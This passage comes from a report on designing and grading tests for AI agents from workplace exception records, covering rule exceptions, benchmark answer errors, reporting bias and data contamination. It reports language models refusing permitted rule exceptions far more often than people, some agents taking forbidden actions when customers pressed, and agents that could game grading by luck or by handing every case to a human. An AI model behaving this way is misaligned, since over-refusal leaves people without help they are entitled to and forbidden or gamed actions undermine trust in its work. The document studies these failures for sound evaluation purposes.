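Good outcome data would help separate better decisions from worse ones, but Alibaba's two measures both have large gaps. Customers rated only 17% of chats, with an average of 3.57 out of 5. After 43% of chats, the customer contacted the company again about the same issue within seven days. The repeat-contact measure covers every chat, but it doesn't distinguish customers who gave up from those who were satisfied, and a customer whom the worker rightly refused may try again.

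The two measures can also disagree. Customers rated chats that the AI agent finished alone 0.86 points lower than similar chats with human workers, yet they were no more likely to come back. Wang and colleagues think the agent solved problems about as often as human workers did, but customers disliked its style. This comparison relies on matching similar chats, so it is weaker evidence than the random assignment of workers. An evaluator would have to decide which measure counts before judging whether the agent did worse.

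Even a reliable outcome doesn't show whether the worker chose well or was lucky. Suppose the dispatcher in the lorry case had booked Halden without asking anyone or checking that its lorry had working refrigeration. The meals might still have arrived cold. A more careful dispatcher might have checked everything, only for Halden's lorry to break down too. A grader that looked only at the delivery receipt would pass the careless dispatcher and fail the careful one. Some agents in Cloud-OpsBench were lucky in the same way, naming the right fault without the evidence for it.

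In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) discuss the objection that if an agent succeeds in an unexpected way, evaluators shouldn't dictate its method. They call this objection "a win is a win". They reply that a test is meant to predict how an agent will behave in use, and an agent that succeeded by luck may fail when the situation changes slightly. This seems right for the lorry, since an agent that never checks the refrigeration will eventually spoil a load. The grader should judge a decision by what the agent could have known at the time. A bad outcome is a reason to review the worker's decision, but it doesn't prove that the decision was wrong.

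### How often would someone else have decided differently?

DosSantos DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2026), in *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, asked people and language models the same questions about when to bend a rule. They wrote ten short scenarios, with six versions of each that ranged from a large violation of the rule to a tiny one. In one scenario, a friend needs flour for a birthday cake and has said not to pay more than $10. The cheapest flour costs between $10.01 and $25, depending on the version. In December 2024, 303 adults in the United States answered one randomly chosen version of each scenario, so about 50 people saw each version. They answered yes or no and explained why.

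When the flour cost $10.01, 92.3% bought it. When a customer wanted to return a shirt that had arrived torn, 72.7% accepted the return, although the policy required shirts to be in their original condition. A smaller majority, 59.6%, approved a pizza delivery to a customer 0.01 miles outside the shop's ten-mile limit.

These figures show how much a reference answer can depend on who happened to be working. If a share *p* of people would make the exception, the probability that two people chosen at random give the same answer is

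p² + (1 − p)².

This is 86% for the flour, 60% for the shirt and 52% for the pizza. A test that took one person's decision about the pizza as the right answer would therefore fail the next person about half the time.

The 13 language models were much stricter than the people. OpenAI's models refused significantly more often than people in all 60 versions of the scenarios, Anthropic's in 58, Meta's in 55 and Google's in 48. All 13 models, including GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are out of date.

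Asking the models to reason from an ethical theory made little difference. When DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues told GPT-4o to judge by consequences, it still refused to buy the flour at $10.01, saying the friend might be upset. Having GPT-4o-mini reason step by step reduced the average gap between its refusal rate and people's from 45.3 to 40.6 percentage points. Fine-tuning, or training a model further on examples, worked better. The table gives the average gap in percentage points.

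| Training | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 42.6 | 37.4 |
| People's yes-or-no answers | 29.3 | 16.2 |
| Answers with explanations | 15.9 | 21.9 |
| Answers with explanations, tested on other scenarios | 23.6 | 15.8 |

Training GPT-4o on 50 answers with explanations per scenario helped more than training it on 303 answers without them. This gives companies a reason to record why a worker made an exception, but a weak one, because Gemini did slightly better without explanations and the GPT-4o results cover different sets of scenarios, since OpenAI's platform rejected some of the training data. The last row is the most useful because it covers scenarios the models had not trained on.

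All of these are survey answers, not workplace records. Nobody risked any money or had to justify the decision to a manager. The participants were also not professionals, who may follow policy more closely, as DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues acknowledge. Nobody could phone the friend, either. GPT-4o refused but advised telling the friend about the price, which may well be what a good assistant would do, but the study counted this only as a refusal.

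In tests, newer models have made mistakes with exceptions other than being too strict. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), leading models answered all 43 straightforward eligibility questions correctly but made mistakes when the rules contained exceptions to exceptions. *SafePyramid* (2026) reports that models often applied an exception because one phrase seemed to fit, even when the context ruled it out. Both results concern exceptions written into the rules. In tests by Devanathan and colleagues, most agents gave in when an ineligible customer politely asked them to waive a rule. A test set therefore needs cases where making an exception is right and similar cases where it is wrong. Otherwise, an agent could score well by always giving the same answer.

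The same difficulty arises with professional judges. *Judge AI* (2026) compares the decisions of a GPT model with those of human judges and describes the model as more formalistic. Human judges can depart from a rule when following it would lead to a bad result, but the study concludes that it may be impossible to know whose decisions were better.

### Policies with several defensible answers

People can also disagree when they are all trying to follow the rules. Amazon's return policy requires most goods to be in "original or unused condition" but does not define the phrase. *DRIP-R* (Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues, 2026) contains 40 return requests built around such ambiguities. In one, a customer has opened a pair of headphones and tested them for about two hours. Each request is paired with ten different simulated customers, giving 400 scenarios. There are seven possible outcomes, including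 a full refund, a partial refund, a refusal and handing the case to a human.

Borkakoty and colleagues tested GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and two open models. All four reached the same outcome in only 4.2% of scenarios, and each reached a different outcome in 13.3%. Outcomes also varied between runs of the same model. Across 98 repeated scenarios, two runs agreed between 28.6% and 69.5% of the time, depending on the model.

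Some of this disagreement arose because the researchers picked 35 of the 40 requests for having drawn different answers from a model in trial runs. The simulated customer also varied from run to run. The human evidence is more convincing, though the sample is small. Three annotators read ten of the requests with the policy and marked every outcome that an employee might plausibly choose. They found an average of 4.1 plausible outcomes per request and did not settle on a single outcome for any request. They agreed most on full refunds and on handing the case to a human.

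DRIP-R therefore has no reference outcome. Instead, a judge model scores how well the policy supports the agent's decision, from 1 to 5. This avoids failing an agent for a defensible choice, but the scores are hard to interpret. When human annotators scored conversations on such scales, they gave exactly the same score only 23% of the time and were within one point 72% of the time. Judge models from different companies mostly ranked the agents' work similarly but disagreed about how good it was. One gave an average of 4.63 for following the policy, while the other two gave about 2.6. An evaluator can use such scores to compare agents, but a score of 4 does not prove that a decision was acceptable.

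### Is it an exception or a mistake?

A reference answer that breaks the written policy may reflect a justified exception or a mistake. The airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark from the company Sierra, show that mistakes are common even when designers write the answers themselves. In each of the 50 original tasks, an agent talks to a simulated customer, follows a policy and changes a booking database.

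Kirgis and colleagues looked for tasks that almost every agent failed, and for tasks that better agents failed more often than weaker ones. They had two language models check the answers, then reviewed every task by hand. They found faults in 25 tasks. In nine, the expected actions broke the airline's policy: five cancelled a booking that the policy did not allow the agent to cancel, three issued certificates when the required conditions had not been met, and one changed a destination. Eight more had ambiguous instructions, and the last eight had errors in the database, the tools or the grading. They also calculated how often 13 agents solved a task in all five attempts. The average was 20.8% on all the tasks and 40.0% after excluding the faulty ones.

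Cuadron, Yu and colleagues at Amazon had already audited the same tasks in *SABER* (2025) and found faults in 24. The two teams gave the same verdict on 41 of the 50 tasks, so even careful auditors disagreed about nearly a fifth of them. The highest accuracy is 58.8% on Princeton's leaderboard for all 50 tasks, *τ-bench (airline, original)*, and 83.1% on its *τ-bench (airline, clean)* leaderboard, which leaves out 24 faulty tasks.

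Language models can help with such audits but cannot replace them. GPT-5 flagged 23 of the 25 tasks that Kirgis and colleagues considered faulty, but also 12 that they considered sound.

Sierra made up the τ-bench tasks, so no manager had approved those cancellations, and the auditors could safely call them errors. In a test built from work records, the designer may have chosen a case because it conflicts with the policy. An auditor who had only the shop's written policy would discard the refund for the neighbour's parcel as an error. The designer therefore has to keep evidence that someone with authority approved the exception. If there is none, the designer should ask such a person whether they would have approved it.

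### Grading without copying the worker

Instead of asking whether the agent copied the worker, a grader can check what any good solution would have to achieve and avoid.

Required outcomes are facts that must be true at the end, such as a load being in a refrigerated lorry by a certain time. They work less well when the agent should refuse, because a correct refusal leaves the database unchanged, and so does an agent that never replies. According to *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the τ-bench airline tasks. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) identifies refusals as the cases in τ²-bench, a later version, where grading by outcome and grading by behaviour give different results. When the agent should refuse, the grader should also require that it looked up the booking and told the customer why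 it was refusing.

An agent that takes a forbidden action, such as spending money without permission, fails however well the case ends. The list of forbidden actions can concentrate on those that change something, such as refunds and bookings. Cuadron and colleagues estimate that each additional wrong action of this kind cut an agent's odds of success by up to 92% on τ-bench's airline tasks. That is partly because τ-bench grades the state of the database, but at work, too, a wrong refund usually does more harm than an unnecessary search.

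A program can check the log for many forbidden actions. If a language model has to do the checking, it should probably check one rule at a time. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) reports that judge models gave significantly different verdicts on 65% to 79% of rules, depending on the model, when they were given all the rules together instead of one alone. Nearly all the changes were towards more lenient verdicts. But a judge that is given only one rule may apply it even when another rule overrides it, so the designer needs to write any such override into the rule itself.

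Evaluators should also report forbidden actions separately from the overall score. In the τ-bench study, two old models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo, had similar scores. But when customers pressed for an action the policy forbade, GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to take it.

When a case has several good answers, the designer can list the acceptable actions after asking the worker, the second reader and anyone else who knows the trade. But a long list makes the test easier to pass by guessing. If four of seven possible outcomes are acceptable, an agent that picks one at random passes more than half the time, so the grader should also check that the agent found the relevant facts before it decided.

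Asking for help deserves credit, because it is often what a competent worker does. An agent could exploit this by handing every case to a human. In DRIP-R, the judge rated conversations that ended with a handover to a human among the most faithful to the policy. One solution is to give full credit only if the agent lacked the authority or information to decide, asked someone who had it, and gave them the facts they needed. The test set should also include ordinary cases in which asking counts as a failure.

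A panel can settle some disputed cases. Its members should do the same kind of work, see only what the worker could have known, and answer separately without learning what the worker did. A small panel does not help much if opinion is closely divided. If 59.6% of all qualified people would approve a request, as with the pizza, a panel of five chosen at random would have a majority for approval only 68% of the time, so a different panel might easily decide the other way. If 92.3% would make the same choice, as with buying the flour, the panel's majority would agree with them over 99% of the time.

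When the vote on a case is close, the designer can accept both answers and grade how the agent reached its decision. Anthropic's advice to use cases on which two experts agree would exclude many of these close cases. Excluding them makes grading more reliable but also removes some of the decisions people find hardest.

### The lorry, with and without the approval

The dispatcher's note doesn't mention that Omar approved Halden, the unapproved carrier. The table compares grading by the note with grading by the rules in the finished test case.

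| What the agent does | Graded by the note | Graded by the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Gets Omar's approval, then books Halden | Pass | Pass |
| Books Halden without asking | Pass | Fail, because it lacked permission |
| Books Norvik, an approved carrier | Fail | Pass, because the lorry arrives in time |
| Phones Omar before looking for a carrier | Fail | Depends on what it does when he asks for the options |
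| Waits for a mechanic until 08:10 | Fail | Fail, because the load is still warming |

If the phone log had been lost, or showed no call to Omar, the right-hand column would stay the same, because it depends on the policy and on who may set it aside, not on what the dispatcher did. If the dispatcher never called, he would fail the test, but the case would still be usable.

The designer needs to find out whether the policy describes how the company works at night. Omar may have told the night staff to use their own judgement and let him sleep. In that case, booking Halden without calling him is not forbidden, and the designer should give the agent Omar's instruction.

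Whether breaking the rule was justified also depends on the alternatives. Norvik could arrive in time, so nobody had to use an unapproved carrier to save the food. If Omar does not pick up, the agent should book Norvik. But if Norvik were seven hours away and no other approved carrier could come, the agent would have to break the rule or let the food spoil. The designer could ask the company or a panel what the agent should do. If they cannot agree, either choice could pass, as long as the agent tried to reach another manager and reported its decision immediately.

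### When the agent does better than the worker

Suppose an agent books Keld, the approved carrier that nobody phoned that night, and its lorry arrives in 50 minutes. Grading by the note would fail this agent, while grading by the rules would pass it but give it the same mark as an agent that waited three hours for Norvik.

To find out whether a solution is better than the worker's, the evaluator can show both to panel members in random order, without saying which is which. Both descriptions should stop before the outcome. The panel members then say which they prefer and why, and the evaluator reports their preferences separately from the pass rate. If the designer only guessed that Keld had a free lorry, the evaluator should say so next to the result.

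The panel also needs to know whose interests count. Anthropic described the loophole that Opus 4.5 found in the flight-booking test as a better solution for the customer. Borkakoty and colleagues call the same solution technically valid but unintended. The airline might have preferred to keep the fare. If the policy allowed the solution, the agent should pass. The company can then close the loophole, and the designer can write a new case with the revised policy.

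An unexpected solution may also show that the reference answer is wrong. If several strong agents fail a case in the same way, the designer should check the answer before counting the failures against them, as Kirgis and colleagues did with τ-bench. If the answer is wrong, the designer has to correct it and regrade every agent on that case. Correcting answers only when a favoured agent fails would gradually bias the test in favour of that agent.

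## Which exceptions are missing from the records?

A test set with a sound answer for every case can still give misleading results about an agent, because its exceptions may differ from those the agent will meet at work. Statisticians call such a systematic difference selection bias. Much of it is reporting bias, which arises because people report some kinds of events more readily than others.

To become a test case, an exception has to get through five stages. Someone must notice it and write it down, the organisation must keep the record, the record must have enough detail to rebuild the situation, and a designer must choose it. The losses compound across these stages. If staff at the lorry company notice 80% of exceptions and write down half of those, and the company keeps 90% of the notes, 40% of which have enough detail, then 144 of every 1,000 exceptions are left for the designer to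 choose from. These losses matter mainly because each stage tends to lose particular kinds of exception.

### From the event to the test set

Many exceptions can go unrecorded, as happened with patient harm in US hospitals. The Office of Inspector General of the US health department (HHS OIG) found 299 cases of harm among 770 patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme that mainly covers older people. For its report *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, HHS OIG checked whether the hospitals had captured these events in their incident reports or other surveillance systems. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, 154 hospitals returned surveys on 266 of the events. The hospitals had missed 49% of them, and HHS OIG could not determine whether another 16% had been captured. Staff had not considered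 the event to be harm in 46% of the missed cases, and the hospital did not normally record events of that kind in 18%.

Many of these events therefore went unreported because no one considered filing a report. The same can happen at the shop, where a clerk who has always let regular customers return goods a few days late may not see this as an exception.

Severe events can be missing from the records too. AHRQ's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* summarises an older HHS OIG study in which hospital staff had voluntarily reported none of the "never events" (grave medical errors that should never happen).

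Other exceptions go unreported because people fear the consequences. Since 1976, NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), so that pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others can report incidents in confidence. Reynard explains in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* that earlier systems disappointed mainly because people hesitated to describe their own errors to an authority that could punish them. Under ASRS, the FAA waives penalties for most unintentional violations if the person reports them within ten days. The waiver brings in reports that would otherwise be missing, but it may also over-represent incidents in which somebody broke a rule. The FAA acknowledges that some people file reports to reduce their own blame, though it considers this increasingly rare.

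The FAA also lists perceived severity among the factors that affect whether people report, and advises against using ASRS reports to work out distributions or trends. *ASRS*, a NASA paper from about 2002 that argues for confidential reporting, similarly warns that voluntary reports "cannot be considered a representative sample" of the events they describe, although people sometimes treat them as one.

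Reports to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) can increase even if flying has not become less safe. NASA welcomed a surge in reports in 2023 as a good sign, according to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* gives 106,087 reports for that year, compared with 65,656 for 2020 and 107,879 for 2019, so much of the rise probably came from the return of air traffic after the pandemic. Near misses in the database more than doubled in a decade, but The New York Times, quoted in Shostack + Friends Blog's *Airline Close Calls*, could not say whether flying had become less safe or people had reported more.

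Collisions between aircraft and animals give a better view of how severity affects reporting. Avionics Today's *FAA Wildlife Strike Report Sees Increased Reporting* (2015) puts the share of strikes reported at 42% for 2004 to 2008 and 47% for the next five years. FAA's *Wildlife Strikes to Civil Aircraft in the United States, 1990–2024* (2025) shows that reported strikes at airports certified for airline traffic rose from 12.70 per 100,000 take-offs and landings in 2000 to 41.29 in 2024. The rate for strikes that damaged the aircraft hardly changed, from 1.40 to 1.46.

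Damaging strikes thus fell from 11% of the reports to 3.5%. The FAA concludes that the industry has become better at documenting every animal an aircraft hits, including small ones that rarely do damage. The drop in the average weight of reported birds, from 0.76 to 0.27 kilograms, supports this. Airports have also become better at keeping large birds away, which probably explains some of the shift. An evaluator who drew test cases from the 2000 reports would still have about three times as many damaging strikes per hundred cases as one who used the 2024 reports.

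Reports that people do file may not survive in a usable form. According to NASA, two analysts screen each report sent to its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). Staff merge reports about the same event, choose which ones to analyse fully and enter in the public database, and destroy the originals to protect the people who wrote them. FAA's *Business Rules* states that less than 20% of reports enter the database. ASRS also excludes accidents and crimes, and forwards reports of them to other agencies. An evaluator who uses the database will therefore miss the worst events and most of the reports that analysts thought less useful.

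Outsiders often see even fewer exceptions. In HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, hospitals had captured 94 harm events. Federal or state rules required them to report 15 of these to the authorities, but they reported five.

A record can also have too little detail to reconstruct the situation. Reynard regrets that a few ASRS reports of possibly serious problems lacked detail. An ASRS analyst could phone the person who wrote such a report, but an evaluator who finds it years later, without a name, cannot. The note "lorry 12 late, sorted" is also too brief, and CloudIR-Bench dropped three cloud providers because their reviews had too little detail. The incidents lost this way are probably more often ones that nobody was going to investigate, since people write less about those. HHS OIG found that hospitals investigated few of the harm events they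 had captured.

Finally, designers' preferences affect which cases they choose. Dramatic incidents are more fun to build than dull ones, and cases with a clear outcome are easier to grade. Convenience also affects the choice. Datadog took many cases from incidents that customers had commented on. At Alibaba, a designer who wanted to use customers' ratings as outcomes would have to discard most of the chats.

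### Near misses and quiet repairs

A near miss leaves no damaged equipment, injured person or angry customer to prompt a report. In 1974 a United Airlines crew narrowly avoided crashing on the approach to Dulles Airport near Washington, and discovered their mistake only after landing. They reported it to United, which warned its own pilots. Six weeks later a TWA crew descended too early at the same place and flew into a mountain, killing everyone aboard. According to NASA, no system existed for passing such warnings between airlines, and this gap led to the creation of the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). An evaluator using only TWA's records would have found the crash but not the near miss.

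Near misses are also useful because they are more common than accidents. The National Academies report *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009) notes that fatal accidents are too rare for changes in their rate to give timely feedback on new equipment or procedures. *Motivations for Incident Reporting* says that near misses happen often enough to allow statistical analysis that accidents do not.

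Workers solve other exceptions so quickly that they don't bother to record them. For example, a dispatcher at the lorry company might notice that a customer's depot closes early because of a local holiday. He phones the driver, who leaves half an hour sooner, and the load arrives on time. The dispatcher doesn't write a note about it because that would take longer than the phone call did.

An evaluation that omits such cases leaves part of the agent's job untested. If the agent takes over from this dispatcher and does not notice the holiday, the driver finds a locked gate and the company has a severe exception. The case was minor only because the dispatcher handled it competently. Evaluators who sort exceptions by severity should therefore consider what was at stake when the problem began, because the outcome depends partly on the worker.

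### Weighting each record by its chance of existing

Evaluators can correct for reporting bias if they know how likely people are to record each kind of exception. In a hypothetical year, the lorry company has 900 minor exceptions and 100 severe ones. Staff record 5% of the minor ones and 90% of the severe ones. The recorded cases are typical of their group. An agent can handle 95% of minor exceptions and 50% of severe ones.

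| | Minor | Severe | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceptions that occur | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Exceptions that staff record | 45 | 90 | 135 |
| Records the agent passes, on average | 42.75 | 45 | 87.75 (65%) |
| Weight of each record | 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20 | 1 ÷ 0.9 = 1.11 | |
| Weighted passes | 855 | 50 | 905 |
| Weighted total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

Severe exceptions make up two-thirds of the records but a tenth of the exceptions that occur, so the agent scores 65% on the records, although it would handle 90.5% of the year's exceptions. Weighting each record by one divided by the chance that such an exception is recorded corrects this. Each minor record then represents 20 minor exceptions, and the score is 905 ÷ 1,000, or 90.5%.

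The correction is only as accurate as the 5% and 90% estimates. To estimate these rates, someone has to find exceptions without using the exception records, then check how many are in those records, as HHS OIG did with hospital patients. The lorry company could check a random sample of deliveries for exceptions, using phone logs and vehicle tracking. If this audit found 40 minor exceptions and two were in the records, the estimate for minor exceptions would be 5%. If four were in the records, the estimate would be 10%, which would halve the weight of each minor record and lower the agent's score to 86.8%.

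Asking workers how often something happens can produce unreliable rates, even though it seems easier. NASA surveyed more than 29,000 pilots to measure how often safety incidents occurred. *Safety survey yields unreliable data* (Wood, 2009) reported the verdict that nobody should use the results to measure rates or trends. Estimates of how likely an event is to be recorded also go out of date. HHS OIG reported in 2012 that hospitals had failed to capture 86% of harm events, compared with 49% in its later study.

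Weighting makes the score less precise, because the 45 minor records now account for 90% of the weight. One more failure among them lowers the score by two percentage points, while one more failure on a severe case lowers it by only about a tenth of a point.

The weighted score is also accurate only if the recorded minor exceptions resemble the unrecorded ones. The recorded ones may well be harder, since a dispatcher is more likely to write down a late delivery that took an hour to sort out than one that took a minute. In that case the weighted score is too low. Splitting the minor exceptions into finer groups, for instance by how long they took to resolve, may help.

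Weighting can't correct for a kind of exception that people never record, because the weight is one divided by the chance of being recorded, and that chance is zero. Suppose the company's dispatchers also solved 200 problems that year without recording them, and the agent can handle 60 of these. It would then handle 965 of 1,200 exceptions, or 80.4%, but the weighted score would still be 90.5%. An evaluator who knew that there were 200 such problems, but not how the agent would do on them, could conclude only that the true figure was between 75.4% (if it failed them all) and 92.1% (if it passed them all).

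### Collecting failures on purpose

Developers often look for cases in which their agent failed rather than sampling at random. This is an efficient way to find weaknesses. If an agent handles 10,000 requests a month and gets 100 wrong, a random sample of 200 will contain about two failures, too few to show a pattern. A developer who reads all 100 failures might find that 30 involve public holidays.

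The same set is useless for estimating how often the agent fails. If the developers add 100 randomly chosen successes to the 100 failures, the set has a failure rate of 50%, compared with 1% in the agent's actual work. ByteDance's benchmark of difficult conversations exaggerated the rate of business risks in a similar way.

Such a set is also unfair to the agent whose failures went into it. A second agent that also gets 1% of requests wrong, but different ones, would score about 99% on the 200 cases while the first scored 50%, even though the two are equally good.

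Developers can correct the failure rate by weighting the cases if they know how they chose them. In this example, they took all 100 failures and 100 of the 9,900 successes, so each failure counts once and each success counts 99 times, which again gives 100 failures in 10,000 cases. But this works only if they found all the failures, and many failures go unnoticed for the same reasons as other exceptions, so a separate random sample is usually safer.

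### How many kinds are still missing?

A test set can also be too narrow, with no example of some kinds of exception that the agent will meet. The Good-Turing estimate, which grew out of Alan Turing's codebreaking in the Second World War, gives a rough idea of how large this gap is:

chance that the next case is of an unseen kind ≈ (number of kinds seen exactly once) ÷ (number of cases).

If a company has 400 exception records, and 60 kinds of exception appear in them just once, then an estimated 60 ÷ 400, or 15%, of future exceptions will be of kinds not in the records. Coverage, the share of future exceptions whose kinds are already in the records, would then be about 85%.

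If we remove one of the 400 records, its kind will be missing from the other 399 only if that record was the sole example of its kind, which is true for 60 of the 400, or 15%. The next record to arrive is in much the same position as the one removed, so its chance of being a new kind is also about 15%.

The estimate assumes that the records are independent draws from the same mixture of exceptions that will produce the next one, so it fails when the work changes. It also depends on what counts as a kind of exception. "Breakdown with a chilled load" and "breakdown with a frozen load" may be one kind or two, and finer categories produce more kinds seen only once. The evaluator should set the categories before counting and check whether a second person sorts the records the same way.

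If two dispatchers write up the same breakdown, a kind of exception that occurred once appears twice, and the estimate comes out too low. If the designer has thrown out similar cases to make the set more varied, almost every kind appears once, and the estimate approaches 100%. The designer should therefore count after merging reports of the same event but before removing similar events.

Even then, the 15% applies only to the next recorded exception. The estimate doesn't account for kinds of exceptions that are never recorded, so the share of exceptions at work that are of a new kind could be much higher.

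The 60 single examples also show how the agent handles kinds of exception rare enough to be new to it, provided that its developers haven't used them to improve it. If the agent fails 12 of the 60, it may well fail about a fifth of the new kinds it meets. Since new kinds make up 15% of cases, these failures would come to about 3% of all recorded exceptions.

### What 300 passes in a row allow

An agent that passes every case can still fail at work. Under the rule of three, the true failure rate after *n* cases without a failure could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, which is 1% for 300 cases.

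An agent that fails 1% of the time has a 0.99 chance of passing one case, so its chance of passing 300 in a row is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. An agent with a higher failure rate would be even less likely to pass them all. Statisticians usually accept a 5% risk of error, so they would conclude from 300 straight passes, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is at most 1%. For an agent that handles 20,000 exceptions a year, 1% would be 200 failures.

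The limit holds only if the cases are independent of one another and a random sample of the exceptions the agent will meet. If a designer makes 300 cases by writing ten versions of each of 30 records, and the agent tends to pass or fail all versions of a record together, the evidence is closer to 30 cases than to 300 and the limit rises to about 10%. DiagnosticIQ had the same problem because many of its questions were nearly identical.

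The limit also holds only if the grader catches every failure. If it catches only half, the true failure rate could be near 2%. The limit applies to all the cases together, so if only 30 of the 300 were severe, the agent's failure rate on severe exceptions could be near 10%.

### Sampling the work itself

One remedy for selection bias is to divide the exceptions into groups and draw cases at random from each, which is called stratified sampling. The US National Academies explain that probability sampling, in which a specified chance mechanism selects the cases, gives a proper basis for statistical conclusions.

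With the lorry company's 1,000 exceptions and time to build 100 test cases, a plain random draw would include about ten severe ones. The designer could instead draw 50 minor and 50 severe cases, and calculate the overall score as

0.9 × (pass rate on minor cases) + 0.1 × (pass rate on severe cases).

The standard error, which is the typical gap between an estimate and the true value, is then about 7 percentage points for the severe pass rate, compared with 16 under the plain draw. For the overall score, it is about 3 points either way.

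A sample drawn from the records would miss any exception that nobody recorded. It is better for the designer to pick deliveries or shifts at random and look for exceptions in the phone logs and tracking data, or to sit beside the dispatcher and take notes. This would probably catch an unrecorded exception such as a depot closing early, but it takes a lot of time. If one delivery in 50 involves an exception, the designer would have to go through about 2,500 deliveries to find 50 exceptions.

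These cases are real, but many have little documentation, so the designer has to invent more of the environment than for an incident the company investigated. People may also work more carefully, or follow the rules more closely, while somebody is watching.

### Varying and combining recorded cases

Designers can expand a small set of cases by changing facts in existing ones. In the lorry case, Norvik could be seven hours away instead of three, Omar might not answer his phone, or the load could be bottled water, which doesn't need cooling. Each change affects what the agent should do, so the variants show whether it notices the details that matter. The flour and pizza scenarios varied the size of the rule violation in this way, and DiagnosticIQ reversed the conditions of its rules.

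Combining two records tests whether an agent can handle problems that happen at the same time. For example, the booking system could go down on the night of the breakdown. SREGym similarly added disturbances alongside its main faults.

A variant is less realistic than the record behind it because no worker ever faced it. The worker's action is no longer evidence of the right answer, so somebody who knows the trade has to work out a new one. The facts may also contradict each other. For example, if Norvik's office confirms bookings only through the system that is down, it can't have confirmed a lorry, and a careful agent may waste time on the contradiction.

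Variants also stay close to their source, so ten versions of a breakdown will not show how an agent deals with a forged delivery note. They should be left out of the Good-Turing count, because copies would make rare kinds look common. They have no natural weight either, because nobody knows how often a lorry breaks down while the booking system is out of order.

### Asking experts for what the records lack

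Evaluators can ask the people who handle exceptions about the kinds that are never recorded, and add those to the evaluation set. An evaluator might ask dispatchers which problems they solve every month without making a note, or use Hoffman's shorter interview about the latest case. Experts can also write cases about events that have not happened yet, such as a strike that closes every approved carrier in a region.

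Cases that experts remember are usually more realistic than cases they invent, which tend to lack the clutter of real work. Neither kind comes with a log to check it against. People remember vivid events best, so the interviews may produce another collection of crises.

A second expert from a different site can point out facts that would be unusual elsewhere, and the designer can add irrelevant messages and documents from real shifts. Neither step shows how often the exception occurs, so the designer cannot use these cases, or the variants, to estimate a failure rate for the work as a whole.

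Evaluators should therefore label each case with its origin and score the groups separately. An agent might pass 92 of 100 randomly sampled cases and 18 of 40 that experts wrote. The combined score of 79% would be misleading, because it depends on how many cases the experts had time to write.

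## Could the agent already know the answer?

The dispatcher needed 18 minutes to find Halden, get permission and book the lorry. An agent that had already read about that night could do it much faster without being any better at handling breakdowns. This is called contamination. It happens when the test case or its answer was in the model's training data, or when the agent can look it up during the test. It differs from hindsight leakage, where the case itself contains information that only became available later.

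| How the agent knows about Halden | Is this a fault in the test? |
|---|---|
| The company published a review of the breakdown, and the model's training data included it | Yes |
| The company fine-tuned the agent on its own tickets | Yes, if they include this ticket or later ones |
| The agent finds the dispatcher's note in the company's knowledge base during the test | Yes |
| The agent finds an older ticket in which Halden rescued another lorry | No, the dispatcher could have read it too |

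Post-incident reviews, court files and forum threads are public, so developers may collect them to train models. Tran and colleagues, for example, cannot rule out that some models were trained on the cloud companies' reviews in CloudIR-Bench.

A deployed agent may well consult past tickets, so a test that hides them all would be unrealistic. A fair test gives the agent only the information that existed before the decision point. An evaluator can do this with a ticket archive by restoring an old copy, but nobody can easily remove what a model learned in training. The evaluator therefore has to choose cases that are unlikely to be in the model's training data, or estimate how much memorization improves its results.

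### Incidents that happen more than once

Fine-tuning on company records is legitimate if the evaluator keeps the training and test records apart. A random split is not enough when incidents recur.

Suppose each month from January to June, a different customer changes the unloading rules at its depot, and the guards there turn away two of the company's lorries. Both times, the dispatcher has to find out the new rule and writes it in the ticket. The evaluator fine-tunes an agent on eight of the 12 tickets and tests it on the other four. The agent learns nothing general, so it passes a case only if it was trained on the other ticket from the same depot.

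| How the evaluator divides the tickets | What the agent has seen | Expected pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| At random | Any eight tickets | 8 ÷ 11 = 73% |
| By date | January to April | 0% |
| By date, adding each new ticket as it arrives | Everything before each case | 2 ÷ 4 = 50% |

With a random split, eight of the 11 other tickets are in the training set, so each test ticket has a 73% chance of having its partner there. With a split by date, the depots in May and June are all new to the agent, so it fails all four cases, as it would at work. If the company lets the agent read new tickets, it will fail with the first lorry at each depot and pass with the second. The random split's 73% is wrong whether or not the agent can read new tickets, partly because it lets the agent use the second lorry's ticket to handle the first lorry.

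*Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (2026) measures a similar effect with a model that predicts when developers will delete a line of code. The model's concordance, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for guessing, was 0.83 when the researchers split the lines into training and test sets by file, but 0.72 when they trained it on earlier data and tested it on later data. Lines that a developer adds together often share the same fate, and splitting by file put some of them in both sets. Keeping them together removed most of the inflation, lowering the score to about 0.75. Evaluators should likewise keep all records of one incident in the same set.

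*Log-based Anomaly Detection of Enterprise Software* (2023), which uses data closer to incident records, also found that most models did worse when the data was split by time. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026), which covers 2,047 datasets, finds random splits adequate for typical data without a time structure. But exception records usually have a time structure, because a fault tends to recur until somebody removes its cause.

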